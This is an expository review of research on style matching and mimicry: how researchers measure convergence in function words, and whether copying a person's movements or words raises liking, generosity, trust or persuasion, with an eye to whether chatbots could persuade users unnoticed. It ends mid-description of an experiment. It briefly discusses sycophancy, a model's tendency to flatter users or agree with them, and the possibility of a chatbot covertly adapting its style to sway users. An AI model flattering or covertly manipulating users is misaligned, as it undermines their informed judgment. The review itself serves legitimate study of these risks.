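# Style matching by AI systems and its effect on persuasion

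## What style matching is and how it is measured in text

Style matching is the tendency of one party in a conversation to write or speak more like the other, whatever the topic. People do it constantly, mostly without knowing it, and chatbots that run on language models can do it too. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "hey so i'm thinking about getting a heat pump but is it gonna be super loud". A reply that matches the user's style might be "nah it's pretty quiet, if you're a few metres away it's like a fridge humming, so i'd only worry if you're putting it under a bedroom window". A reply that doesn't might be "A heat pump is fairly quiet. The sound at a distance of a few metres resembles the hum of a refrigerator, and noise becomes a concern only with installation beneath a bedroom window."

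Both answers give the same advice. The first matches the user's writing style, including the lower case and the chatty "i" and "you". It has three personal pronouns and three articles, while the second has no personal pronouns and eight articles. Nobody can tell from reading them whether the first answer would persuade the user more, or whether the user would know why.

### Why people converge

Sociolinguists call this kind of adjustment accommodation. The main theory of it is communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues began to develop in the 1970s. A speaker can adjust towards the other party (convergence) or away from them (divergence). According to Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, people converge when they want to reduce social distance and diverge when they want to keep it. A speaker can also overaccommodate,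 for example by slowing down and simplifying their speech for a listener who needs neither, and may then fail to build rapport. The theory covers accent, pauses, posture and even dress as well as words. Psychologists also study copied movements separately, as the chameleon effect.

Giles's tradition explains convergence largely by motive. People want the other person's approval, or want to be understood, and sounding alike helps with both. The rival explanation, which psychologists call priming, doesn't depend on motive. Hearing a word or a construction makes it easier to produce a moment later, so it turns up in the reply. *Coordinating Chaos* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2025), a review of 25 ways to measure convergence, traces the use of priming to explain dialogue to a model that Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed in 2004.

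Style matching can be as small as repeating a preposition. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) describes a 1982 telephone experiment in which shopkeepers who were asked "At what time does your shop close?" were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than "five o'clock". It seems unlikely that they added the "at" to win the caller's approval.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee then studied film scripts, where the motive of earning goodwill is missing because a screenwriter writes both sides of the dialogue and any goodwill goes to a fictional character. In about 220,000 exchanges from 617 films, characters still converged on all nine classes of grammatical words that the researchers counted, though less than people did on Twitter. This supports the view that convergence is a reflex, or at least a habit so ingrained that it no longer needs a motive,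 but it does not rule motive out. Screenwriters may have absorbed from real conversation how people sound when they want to get along, and other studies have found that convergence between real people varies with status and gender, which priming alone does not obviously explain.

### Style, agreement and content

Style matching is different from sycophancy, though the two are easy to confuse. AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its users, praise them or avoid challenging them. A chatbot could match the heat-pump buyer's lower-case style while telling them that the purchase is a mistake. It could also flatter the buyer by calling the purchase a brilliant idea, but do so in formal, legalistic prose unlike the buyer's own.

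Personalisation also differs from style matching. It means fitting a message to known facts about its recipient, such as that the buyer lives in a terraced house with thin walls. It usually changes what the message says, though it may change the style as well. An experimenter who gives one group a chatbot that copies their style, agrees with them more and mentions their house cannot tell which of these caused any difference in persuasion.

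Studies of human conversation suggest that people can match each other's style without agreeing. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) examined some 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and another 50,000 from oral arguments before the US Supreme Court. People echoed the other party's grammatical words more when they were trying to convince someone who held the opposing view. The film scripts hint at a similar pattern. Among 24 couples from romantic comedies, those who quarrelled converged more in their use of articles such as "the", although the sample was too small for statistical significance. The Wikipedia and Supreme Court result also needs some caution, because its measure ignores message length. Later work used this weakness to challenge the paper's better-known claims about power.

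### Liking, trust, compliance and attitude change

Writers on the subject also tend to run together several things that matching might do to a person:

- Liking: the person finds the other party pleasant or friendly.
- Trust: the person is willing to rely on what the other party tells them.
- Compliance: the person does what the other party asks, such as tipping, donating or buying.
- Attitude change: the person's stated opinion moves, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

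Someone shopping for a heat pump might enjoy a chat with an AI system without believing what it says, or believe it and still not buy. In *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*, Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016) review earlier research and write that alignment can make people more persuasive. One of their two examples is larger tips, but a diner who tips more has not changed their mind about anything. This is a small mistake in a paper about measurement, but it matters much more when someone cites the tips as a reason to expect chatbots to shift votes.

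### Why researchers count function words

To measure style apart from content, researchers mostly count function words, which are short grammatical words such as pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions and negations. *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais, 2011) cites an estimate that function words make up 0.05% of the English vocabulary but 55% of the words people use. They also depend much less on the topic than nouns and verbs do. A writer discussing heat pumps will soon need the words "heat pump", but the two answers above show that the number of articles is largely up to the writer.

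These words are also useful for studying hidden influence because people do not keep track of them. Hardly anyone can say how many prepositions were in the sentence they just heard. Yet each person's rates of using these words are steady enough that scholars use them to work out who wrote an anonymous text.

Most studies count the words in each class with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which looks up every word of a text in a list for each class. In the version used in the Twitter study, the list of articles has 3 entries and the list of prepositions has 60.

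Function words are only part of style. The lower-case letters and loose punctuation of the first heat-pump answer are probably the first things a reader would notice, but they don't affect the counts. Function words also carry some content. When two people talk about one of them, for example, one will often say "I" where the other says "you". On Twitter, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais found convergence on 13 of the 14 word classes they focused on, and the exception was second-person pronouns.

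### The LSM score

The most common measure is the language style matching score, or LSM score, which goes back to work by James Pennebaker and colleagues. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, use the standard version, with eight classes of function word: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs, adverbs and negations. For each class, let a be the percentage of one person's words that fall into it, and b the percentage of the other's. Then

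LSM score for the class = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

and the overall score is the average over the classes. (In practice a very small number goes into the denominator as well, to avoid dividing by zero.)

If personal pronouns make up 12% of one person's words and 8% of the other's, the difference is 4 and the sum is 20, so the score for that class is 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. If articles make up 5% and 9%, the difference is again 4 but the sum is only 14, so the score is 1 − 4/14 = 0.71. The same difference lowers the score more in a rarer class. With only these two classes, the overall score is the mean of the two scores, 0.76.

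Although the scale runs from 0 to 1, a score of 0.76 is not high. According to the LIWC guidance that Durandard and colleagues quote, most conversations score between 0.83 and 0.94, and other texts usually score between 0.75 and 0.88. Any two pieces of ordinary English share a lot of grammar, so most of the scale goes unused, and a score means little unless it is compared with one from a similar setting.

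### The coordination score

The second measure comes from the Twitter study. It works on single messages and their replies, and records only whether each one contains a given feature, for instance at least one negation:

coordination score = P(reply has the feature, given that the message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose that 45% of one person's replies to a certain friend contain a negation, and that this rises to 60% when the friend's message contains one. The coordination score is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. A score of zero means that the friend's negations make no difference, and a negative score means divergence. A score of 0.15 would be high. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026), which applied the score to real ChatGPT conversations, also measured two collections of dialogue between people and found averages of about 0.02 to 0.04 across classes of function word.

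The second term is the replier's usual rate with that same partner, so two friends do not score higher simply because they talk alike. The score also has a direction, so it can show that one person adapts and the other does not. The LSM score misses this because it is the same whichever person is a and whichever is b.

### What the two scores miss

The main weakness of the LSM score is that two people can score highly without having adapted to each other. Two solicitors who trained at the same firm would probably score highly on letters they wrote before they met. Doyle and colleagues raise this problem with a well-known finding that speed daters with similar function-word rates were more likely to want to meet again. They suggest the score may have reflected similar backgrounds rather than any adjustment during the date.

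They also describe an extreme case in which a replier uses articles only when the other person has not. If the other person uses articles in half of their messages, the replier does too, and an LSM score that compares those two shares is close to a perfect 1. The coordination score for the same pair is 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, which is strong divergence.

Doyle and colleagues then simulated 500 pairs of speakers with a known amount of adaptation. The LSM score was highest when there was no adaptation, and fell as repliers moved toward or away from their partner's style. The test is harsh because every simulated speaker started with the same habits, whereas real people who start far apart and become more alike will raise their score. But researchers cannot tell from a high LSM score alone whether either speaker adapted.

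The coordination score deals with that problem and has troubles of its own, one of them arithmetical. With a little algebra, Doyle and colleagues rewrite it as

coordination score = (1 − P(message has the feature)) × (P(reply has it, given that the message has it) − P(reply has it, given that the message lacks it))

The replier from before uses a negation in 60% of replies to messages that contain one and in 30% of replies to messages that don't. If half of the messages contain a negation, the score is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. If nine in ten do, it is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, a fifth as high, even though the replier's behavior hasn't changed. The score also has a ceiling when replies nearly always contain the marker, so someone who uses an article in 98% of replies cannot score above 0.02 on articles. This is a practical problem with chatbots, because they often write long replies, and a long reply nearly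 always contains an article. Doyle and colleagues proposed a statistical model that works with log-odds, which have no such ceiling, and in their simulations it recovered the true amount of adaptation much more consistently.

Message length is a bigger problem. Long messages tend to get long replies, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given feature. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, point out that this could produce spurious coordination even on words whose second letter is "r". They reanalyzed the Supreme Court and Wikipedia data, measuring how much knowing whether a message contains a feature helps predict whether the reply contains it, first without controlling for the reply's length and then with that length held constant. For lawyers replying to judges, holding length constant cut the apparent coordination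 on impersonal pronouns by a factor of 6.7, on articles by 4.8 and on auxiliary verbs by 5.3. For judges replying to lawyers, it cut the apparent coordination on five of the eight word classes to almost zero.

Later studies weakened the claim that people echo the powerful more than the powerless. Gao and colleagues found that the gap between lawyers and judges shrank drastically once they allowed for length. Xu, Cole and Reitter used regression models on two datasets and found that the effect of power vanished or even reversed. However, in at least one of their datasets, Gao and colleagues found some coordination that neither length nor the general context of the conversation could explain. So people do seem to converge on function words from one message to the next, but by much less than the first large studies suggested.

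A shared topic can also look like style matching. Two people who are talking about a lost dog will both say "he" a lot. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee checked for this in their film scripts by comparing a line with the other character's second reply after it, which is probably still on the same subject, as well as the first. Convergence was always weaker with the second reply, sometimes dramatically so, and a shared topic alone would not produce such a drop. An LSM score for a whole conversation can't be checked this way because it pools all of each person's words and ignores their order.

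Without pooling, though, the LSM score becomes erratic. In a ten-word message, one article is 10% of the words and two are 20%, so one extra article lowers the score for articles from 1 to 0.67. The score is about 0 if only one of the messages has an article, and 1 if neither does. Litterer and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages with about the same true coordination differed by up to 0.15 in their LSM score solely because of their length. That difference is wider than the usual range for conversations.

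Whether language models appear to match their users' style more or less than people match each other's can depend on the measure. Durandard and colleagues used the LSM score and found that language models matched less, while Blevins used the coordination score and found that ChatGPT matched more.

Researchers in Giles's tradition use questionnaires to measure what the person on the receiving end perceives, which neither score records. Someone may report that the other party made no effort to adapt even when the word-count score is high, or report effort when it is low. Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles (2025), in *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research*, criticize earlier studies for measuring the theory's central ideas inconsistently and offer a standard set of questions, which they tested on three samples of roughly 350 to 420 people each.

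### What would have to be true

Giles and Gardikiotis distinguish between settings that users choose and adaptation by a machine without their knowledge. The second kind is the worrying one. But style matching can persuade users without their noticing only if several claims are all true. If any of them is false, chatbots may sound like their users without being more persuasive.

1. People respond differently to someone who copies them, and the copying itself is the cause, rather than warmth or agreement that happens to come with it.
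2. Copied words are enough to produce the effect. A chatbot that works in text has no posture or gestures to copy with.
3. Language models really do adapt to the user in front of them, beyond the likeness that a shared topic and message length would produce anyway.
4. The effect survives when the copier is a machine and the user knows it.
5. It reaches past liking and trust, to what people do or what they think.
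6. Users do not notice the matching, or do not connect it with their own change of mind.

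## Whether copying a person's movements makes them like and help you

Psychologists have mostly studied the copying of movements rather than words. In the standard experiment, a research assistant, called a confederate, pretends to be another participant and copies the real participant's posture and gestures during a shared task. The confederate then leaves the room, and the participant rates them. The early experiments suggested that copying was an easy way to win people over. Several later experiments with better comparisons found a small effect or none, and much of the original effect may have come from how confederates behaved towards the people they did not copy.

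### The 1999 experiment

Interest in the subject grew rapidly after *The Chameleon Effect* (Chartrand and Bargh, 1999) reported that people copy strangers without noticing and like strangers who copy them. In the experiment on copying, 35 students described photographs with two confederates in turn, one who kept rubbing their face and one who kept shaking a foot. The students rubbed their own faces more with the face-rubber and shook their feet more with the foot-shaker, though the foot-shaking result narrowly missed statistical significance.

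FORRT's *The chameleon effect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate Chartrand and Bargh's 1999 paper, with mixed results. Förster, Röseler and Felser, in *Replication of the Chameleon Effect (Chartrand & Bargh, 1999, Study 1)*, retested whether people copy others and found that they copied smiles but not foot shaking or face rubbing. The atlas lists no direct replication of the experiment on liking, which is more relevant to this section.

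In that experiment, 78 students each spent 15 minutes with a confederate, taking turns describing what they saw in photographs. With about half of the students, the confederate mirrored their posture, movements and mannerisms. With the rest, she sat in a relaxed, neutral position, with both feet on the floor and her hands on the photographs or in her lap. With both groups, she kept a neutral expression and avoided eye contact. The students then filled in a questionnaire alone. Two questions asked how likable the other participant was and how smoothly the interaction had gone. Eight others asked about the task and helped to hide those two.

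Chartrand and Bargh excluded four students who suspected the confederate and two uncopied students who happened to sit in the same neutral pose as she did. Of the remaining 72, the 37 copied students rated her likability 6.62 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.91 for the 35 uncopied students. The average ratings for smoothness were 6.76 and 6.02. The difference in liking was 0.56 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a medium-sized effect. Researchers use this unit to compare studies with different rating scales.

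The confederates knew which students they were copying, and could have been warmer towards them without meaning to. The researchers filmed 22 of the sessions and had two judges rate the confederate's smiles, eye contact, friendliness and apparent liking for the student. The ratings did not differ significantly between sessions with and without copying. This check was sensible but weak, because each group had only 11 sessions and the rating scale was coarse. The judges' average rating for friendliness was exactly 3 out of 6 in every filmed session with copying.

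### Helping, spending and persuasion

People can rate a stranger highly without doing anything for them, so later researchers looked at how people act after someone copies their movements. *Of Chameleons and Consumption* (Tanner, Ferraro and colleagues, 2008) describes two experiments that Rick van Baaren and colleagues published in 2004. When an experimenter dropped some pens, participants whom the experimenter had copied picked up more of them. Copied participants also gave more to a charity that the experimenter introduced.

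This work may soon get a proper test. Westfal, Mischkowski and colleagues plan to repeat and extend it in *Mimicry and prosocial behavior*, a registered replication, which means that a journal commits, before the results are known, to publishing them. *Psychological Science* has accepted the plan in principle, but no results seem to be public as of December 2026.

Tanner and colleagues tested whether the goodwill would extend to a product. A facilitator introduced participants to a new drink, copying some of them and not others. The researchers discreetly measured how much people drank and then asked for their opinions. In one experiment, some facilitators also admitted that they had a personal interest in what participants thought of the product. Tanner and colleagues predicted that this would strengthen the effect, even though it would normally put a customer on guard, because copied people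 would feel more helpful and would now see that the facilitator needed help. Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues (2023) summarize the results in *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management*. They report that copied participants thought better of the drink, even when they knew of the facilitator's interest. They also say that the facilitator copied words as well as gestures, so the effect might not have come from movement alone.

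Some experiments in real shops have found surprisingly large effects. Kulesza and colleagues report that customers in their earlier beauty shop experiment spent about 101 zlotys when the saleswoman copied them and 41 when she did not. In 2023 they studied a hotel reception and a grocery shop's complaints desk, where staff copied customers' words instead of their movements. If a hotel guest said "my reservation for today is a double room", the receptionist repeated it back. With other guests, the receptionist answered only "yes", "clear" or "done".

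The 60 copied guests rated the receptionist 5.99 out of 7 on average, while the 60 others gave an average of 4.03. That gap is 1.83 standard deviations, about as wide as the gap in height between men and women. Copied guests also rated the hotel higher, at 4.50 compared with 3.08. At the grocery shop, where only 46 customers took part, copied customers rated the staff 6.41 and the others rated them 5.61. But a guest who hears only "yes", "clear" and "done" may well find the receptionist rude, so the experiment can't show whether the gap arose because guests liked being copied or because the others disliked the curt replies.

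Muniak, Genschow and colleagues (2024), in *The spillover effect of mimicry*, made a fairer comparison in two field experiments with 460 people. The experimenter either copied people's words or behaved naturally, and then either the experimenter or somebody else asked for a donation to charity. People who had been copied were more likely to give, whoever asked, but did not give larger sums. The researchers concluded that the effect was weaker than earlier research and theory had assumed.

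Copying might also make people more persuasive without making them more likable. Chartrand and Bargh describe a 1969 experiment in which interviewers thought a man was better informed when he copied their gestures, but did not like him more. In two experiments in the 2000s, Lyn van Swol and a colleague had confederates argue with participants, in one case about whether to build a pub on campus. According to Kulesza and colleagues, participants found the confederates who copied them more persuasive but did not like them significantly more in either experiment. However, people can find someone persuasive without changing their own minds.

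### Copying by a virtual person

Virtual reality allows a cleaner test. A program records each participant's head movements and makes a virtual person repeat them a few seconds later. In the comparison group, the virtual person makes head movements recorded from someone else. The voice, face and script are the same for everyone, the head moves naturally in both groups, and no confederate can accidentally reveal which result the researchers hope for.

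In the first such experiment, by Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee in 2005, a virtual speaker argued for a controversial rule that would make students carry identification on campus. Participants agreed with the speaker more when it copied their head movements with a four-second delay. It is one of the few experiments on bodily copying to measure agreement with a message rather than liking.

Hale and Hamilton (2016), in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*, found weaker evidence that copying people's movements builds rapport or trust. In their first study, 50 participants took turns describing photographs with two virtual women, one of whom mirrored their head and torso movements after one or three seconds. Participants reported slightly more rapport with the woman who copied them, 0.69 against 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not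 trust her more, feel more similar or closer to her, or find the conversation smoother. The difference in rapport may be due to chance, because when researchers test that many ratings, one will quite often come out positive by chance alone.

Hale and Hamilton then ran a second study and registered their predictions and analysis in advance. Each of 40 participants met four virtual people, two of whom copied them. The researchers calculated that this gave them a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in their first study. They found no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. They also put participants in a virtual maze, where the virtual people advised them which way to go. Participants followed the advice about 63% of the time whether or not the adviser had copied them.

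Hale and Hamilton concluded that their first result may have been a false positive. But average ratings in the second study were higher for the virtual people who copied participants, by roughly 0.1 to 0.25 standard deviations, so a very small effect remains possible.

Copying can even backfire. When a woman raises her right hand, a man facing her can copy her by raising his left hand, as her reflection in a mirror would, or his right hand. Researchers call the first mirror-wise copying and the second anatomical copying. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* (Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues, 2020) compared the two using a virtual man called VIRTUO, who asked 117 Dutch speakers about groceries, including what ketchup tastes like. VIRTUO copied their head movements mirror-wise, copied them anatomically, or repeated the previous participant's movements. Afterwards, participants rated how much they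 liked VIRTUO and how friendly, funny, attractive and intelligent he was.

Ratings were highest for mirror-wise copying and lowest for anatomical copying, which did significantly worse than no copying. Casasanto and colleagues describe the two kinds as having opposite effects, but the benefit of mirror-wise copying is doubtful. In their planned analysis, a gap this large between mirror-wise copying and no copying would turn up by chance about one time in five. It became significant only in one of the further tests they chose after seeing the data. The evidence is firmer that people preferred mirror-wise to anatomical copying. A chatbot can't make this mistake because text has no left and right, but people evidently don't like every kind of similarity.

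In *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*, Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023) count seven papers on copying by virtual humans. Three report positive effects, two report mixed effects and two report none. In one of the positive papers, Béatrice Hasler and colleagues found that Jewish Israelis felt more sympathy for a virtual Palestinian who copied their posture. In an earlier review, Hale and Hamilton (2016) call effects of being copied, such as liking, "fragile".

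Defenders of the effect can reply that virtual people are not convincing enough for their copying to work. Hale and Hamilton answer that their participants felt about as much in the company of another person as people usually do in such experiments, and that other well-known psychological findings appear in virtual reality. Even if the defenders are right, their argument doesn't support the claim that chatbots gain influence by copying, because a chatbot is also an artificial partner and is less lifelike than a virtual person.

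### Mixed results with people and video

Researchers who went back to human confederates have not settled the question. In *The affiliative consequences of same-race and cross-race mimicry*, Majka, White and colleagues (2020) had participants write about either social exclusion or a neutral topic, then meet a confederate of their own or another race who either copied their movements or did not. The effect of copying on liking depended on the confederate's race among participants who had written about the neutral topic, but not among those who had written about exclusion. The researchers say they could not conclusively replicate the classic result.

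Wicher, Krumhuber and colleagues (2025), in *How choice and motor mimicry affect affiliation*, compared copied movements with copied opinions. Their 63 participants pointed to whichever of two paintings they preferred. For some participants, a confederate then chose the same painting or the other one, pressing a button to avoid copying the gesture. For the rest, the confederate had a different pair of paintings and pointed with the same arm movement or a different one. Each participant met one confederate who matched them in 17 of 25 trials and another who matched them in 8.

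Participants rated the confederate who usually shared their taste in paintings 0.78 points warmer on a six-point scale. Copying their movements made a difference of 0.06 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that people care much more about agreement than about matching mannerisms, which would make sycophancy a stronger influence than style. But Wicher, Krumhuber and colleagues did not register the study in advance, and their confederates copied movements anatomically, the kind of copying that people disliked in VIRTUO. In the painting-choice group, 13 of the 31 people worked out the purpose of the study and realized that they were dealing with confederates, compared with 7 of 32 in the movement group, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

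By contrast, one of the largest experiments found one of the largest effects. Bocian, Myslinska Szarek and colleagues (2022), in *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, told 653 Polish participants that they were in a live video chat with a woman who would try to guess their emotions, but she was an actress in a recording. A voice in their headphones told participants which emotion to show. In one version, the actress then showed the same emotion, and in the other her face stayed still. Participants who saw their expressions copied rated their liking for her at 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for the others, a gap of about one standard deviation.

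With 653 people, this is very unlikely to be chance. But participants had been told that the woman was trying to read their faces, so she seemed to have understood them if she returned their expression and seemed not to be trying if she never moved. The effect is also suspiciously large, because copying a few facial expressions apparently affected liking more than honesty at work did. In the same experiment, some participants read that the woman had altered her time sheet to hide being late, and others that she always admitted to being late. The honest version raised liking by 1.10 points, and copying expressions instead of keeping still raised it by 1.26.

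Kulesza's group later used the video method with a third version, in which the actress made random facial expressions. Participants still liked her more when she copied them than when her face was blank, but not significantly more than when it moved at random. Each group had only about 20 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### How the comparison group can create the effect

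The still face is an example of the most serious fault in this research. Experimenters treat the uncopied group as a neutral baseline, but they have given it an unpleasant treatment. People copy each other all the time, so a confederate who must never copy is behaving oddly. Casasanto and colleagues point out that suppressing a natural habit may be harder than following it, and that the other person may notice the strain. If the uncopied group likes the confederate less, the difference might come from the benefit of being copied or from the discomfort of sitting with someone unnaturally still.

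Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research*. Psychology students interviewed 538 people for seven minutes each, behaving in one of five ways. The last column of the table shows each group's average rank when all 538 ratings are ordered from lowest to highest.

| What the interviewer did | People interviewed | Median liking (1 to 7) | Average position among all ratings |
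|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the person's movements | 235 | 5.86 | 57th percentile |
| Had no instructions about movement | 74 | 5.71 | 52nd percentile |
| Made random natural movements | 81 | 5.71 | 49th percentile |
| Snapped fingers or turned a pen | 72 | 5.43 | 44th percentile |
| Sat still | 76 | 4.79 | 34th percentile |

People liked interviewers who copied them significantly more than those who sat still, as in the 1999 study. But they did not like the copiers significantly more than interviewers who moved at random or just carried on the conversation. The median rating was 1.07 points higher for copying than for sitting still, but 0.92 points of that difference appeared without any deliberate copying.

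The experiment has weaknesses. Two students collected the data for the uninstructed group separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. The students may also have copied people spontaneously, but this hardly matters if the question is whether deliberate copying adds anything to ordinary good manners. The interviewers practised for only about half an hour, and skilled copiers might have done better.

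The same pattern appears in earlier work. Trzmielewska and colleagues gathered 18 comparisons of copied and uncopied people and found an average effect on liking of 0.85 standard deviations. The simple average of the effects they list is about 1.0 in the ten comparisons that used only a motionless confederate or face, and about 0.56 in the seven where the comparison confederate moved. Different research teams favored different designs, so the designs may not explain the whole gap. The choice of comparison also doesn't explain why an effect of 0.56 remained when the confederate moved.

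Some of that remainder may come from confederates knowing that they are copying someone. People often copy each other without noticing, but experimenters have to tell a confederate whom to copy, and even a confederate who has not heard the hypothesis can probably guess it. In their 2023 review, Wicher and colleagues note that confederates would have to keep their smiles, eye contact and tone of voice the same for everyone, which takes excellent acting. Copying someone also requires watching them closely, which may make the confederate seem more interested in them.

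Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose copying increases liking by only 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment with 72 people, like the one in 1999, would have about a 13% chance of detecting this. Its result would be statistically significant only if the observed gap were at least 0.47 standard deviations, more than twice the true one. So if many teams run small experiments and publish mainly the successes, the published effects will be far too large, even if everyone is honest. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 would require nearly 400 people in each group, but most of the experiments on liking had fewer than 130 people in total.

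Trzmielewska and colleagues looked for signs of such selective publication among their 18 comparisons and found none. But they didn't correct the average for it, and a test on only 18 results can easily miss it. Some of the inputs to the average also look unreliable. For one experiment with 54 people, they list an effect of 0.62 and a p-value of 0.64, which can't both be right in a simple comparison of two groups.

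People may also like a partner who responds to them, whether or not the response is a copy. In a 2013 experiment that Wicher and colleagues describe, Caroline Catmur and Cecilia Heyes had people lift a hand or foot and then showed them a hand or foot lifting on a screen. People enjoyed the task more, and were more willing to help the researcher, when their movement reliably triggered one on the screen. It made no difference whether the limb on the screen matched the one they had lifted. VIRTUO is a counterexample, because people rated him lower when he copied them anatomically, even though he responded just as reliably. But if Catmur and Heyes are right, any responsive partner would get most of the benefit, and a chatbot already responds to everything its user writes.

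### How large the effect probably is

The effect of copying depends mostly on what it is compared with. People clearly prefer someone who copies them to someone who sits motionless or keeps a blank face, by roughly half to one standard deviation. Compared with a person who behaves normally, the benefit of deliberate copying is probably between zero and a quarter of a standard deviation. On the nine-point scale that Chartrand and Bargh used in 1999, that would be at most about 0.3 points, rather than the 0.7 they found.

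This range is a judgment, not the result of a formal analysis. It is based mainly on the virtual-reality studies and the five-way comparison by Trzmielewska and colleagues, with less weight given to older experiments that found larger effects, even those in which the confederates moved. The most informative result on helping comes from Muniak and colleagues, who copied people's words rather than their movements and found that this made them somewhat more likely to donate but no more generous. There is too little evidence on bodily copying to estimate its effect on people's opinions.

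## Whether copying a person's words has the same effect

A text chatbot can copy only a person's words, so experiments on copied words are the best guide from human psychology to the effect it might have. In some of these experiments, diners and passers-by became more generous after somebody repeated their words back to them, but in the best-controlled ones, copying made no measurable difference. Most of the experiments involved repeating whole words and phrases, which is cruder than matching how often somebody uses pronouns and articles.

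### Tips and donations

*Mimicry for money* (van Baaren and colleagues, 2003) describes the best-known experiment, in which a Dutch waitress repeated the orders of half her customers word for word. To the others, she said something cheerful such as "Coming right up!", according to Loose Wire Blog's *Copy the customer, get a bigger tip* (2003), which summarizes a news report in *Nature*. When she repeated the order, her average tip almost doubled, to nearly 3 guilders, or about $1.20.

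As with the curt hotel receptionist, "Coming right up!" may have seemed offhand and lowered the tips. In a second experiment, van Baaren and colleagues also recorded the average tip before the experiment began. Customers tipped more than this baseline when the waitress repeated their order, so an offhand reply can't explain the whole effect. But the baseline customers came earlier, and a waitress who knows that psychologists are counting her tips may be nicer than usual.

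Lelonkiewicz, Pickering and Branigan (2021) raise a similar worry in *Does it pay to imitate?* The researchers asked the waitresses to treat all customers consistently, but did not report checking whether they did. The first experiment also depended on one person's manner, since van Baaren and colleagues describe a single waitress. ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?* instead gives the sample as 59 waiting staff.

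Copying a person's words seems to increase giving outside restaurants too. In *Mimicry and Propagation of Prosocial Behavior in a Natural Setting*, confederates asked 210 passers-by for directions. They copied the words of some, copied both the words and the gestures of others, and did not copy the rest. Further down the street, a second stranger asked each passer-by for money. The people who had been copied were more likely to give, and they gave more. Muniak and colleagues did not find larger gifts in their field experiments, so the evidence that copying increases the amount people give is weaker than the evidence that it makes them more likely to say yes.

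### Copying an opponent in a negotiation

Negotiations by text chat are closer to a chatbot conversation, and more is at stake than a tip. In *Early words that work*, Swaab, Maddux and Sinaceur (2011) used an exercise in which a recruiter and a job candidate settle eight issues, such as salary and location. Each side earns points for the terms it gets. They want opposite things on some issues but can both gain by trading on others.

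The first experiment involved 33 pairs of business students in Thailand, with one student in each pair playing a recruiter and the other a candidate. The researchers told a third of the recruiters to copy the candidate's language during the first ten minutes, including any emoticons, jargon and abbreviations. They told another third to do so only during the last ten minutes, and gave the rest no such advice. Early copiers earned 6,182 points on average, late copiers 4,345 and the others 4,691. Candidates did not earn significantly fewer points when the recruiter copied them.

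The apparent benefit is large, but each average comes from only 11 recruiters, and the gap between early copying and no copying narrowly missed statistical significance. The early copiers also reported copying 35% of the time in the first ten minutes and 28% in the last ten, so they hardly followed the instruction about timing.

Swaab and colleagues then repeated the exercise with 24 pairs of Dutch and American executives. Early copiers earned 6,183 points and late copiers 4,758. Candidates also trusted early copiers more, rating them 5.83 out of 7, compared with 4.40 for late copiers. But every recruiter was told to copy at some point, so the experiment can't show whether copying early helped or copying late did harm.

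The transcripts are another reason for doubt. Recruiters told to copy early echoed the candidate about three times in the first ten minutes, and those told to copy late did so about once. It would be surprising if two extra echoes at the start of an hour-long negotiation added 1,425 points. Early copiers also echoed more positive words, such as "great" and "exciting", so the candidates may have been responding to enthusiasm. Late copiers more often echoed words such as "ok" and "agree", which a recruiter who was making concessions would say anyway.

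In *When Asking “What” and “How” Helps You Win*, Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2020) ran a shorter version of the exercise with 42 pairs of students. When neither partner was told to copy the other, the pair together earned 6,909 points. The total rose to 9,050 when one partner was told to and 10,800 when both were. People rated their rapport with a partner who copied them at 16.8 on a scale from 3 to 21, compared with 12.3 in pairs without copying. They also rated trust and liking higher, but not significantly.

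The participants told to copy also read that good rapport was key to a good deal, while the others read that they should focus on their own best outcome. Any effect may therefore have come from the copiers being friendlier rather than from the copying itself. Muir and colleagues reply that none of the copiers mentioned rapport as a goal when asked to recall the instructions.

The researchers also excluded ten pairs who failed to settle all eight issues. Eight of these came from the 28 pairs with at least one copier, and two came from the 14 pairs without one. If copying makes some negotiations fail, excluding those failures makes copying look better than it is.

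Muir and colleagues found that matching on question words such as "how" and "why" best explained the higher joint scores. If they are right, copying helped because negotiators who ask each other questions learn what the other side wants. A partner who asked good questions in a different style might do just as well.

### When a computer does the copying

A computer program can copy a person's words without also smiling more or trying harder. Lelonkiewicz and colleagues used one in the most direct test of whether copied words make people friendlier or more cooperative. They recruited British adults online and told them they would be working with another participant, but the partner was actually a program.

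On each turn, the participant saw two pictures and either typed a name for one or picked the one their partner had named. Ten of the pictures had two common names, such as "eraser" and "rubber". A few turns after the participant named one of these, it appeared again with a name that seemed to come from the partner. This name was always the participant's own word for half of the participants and always the alternative for the rest.

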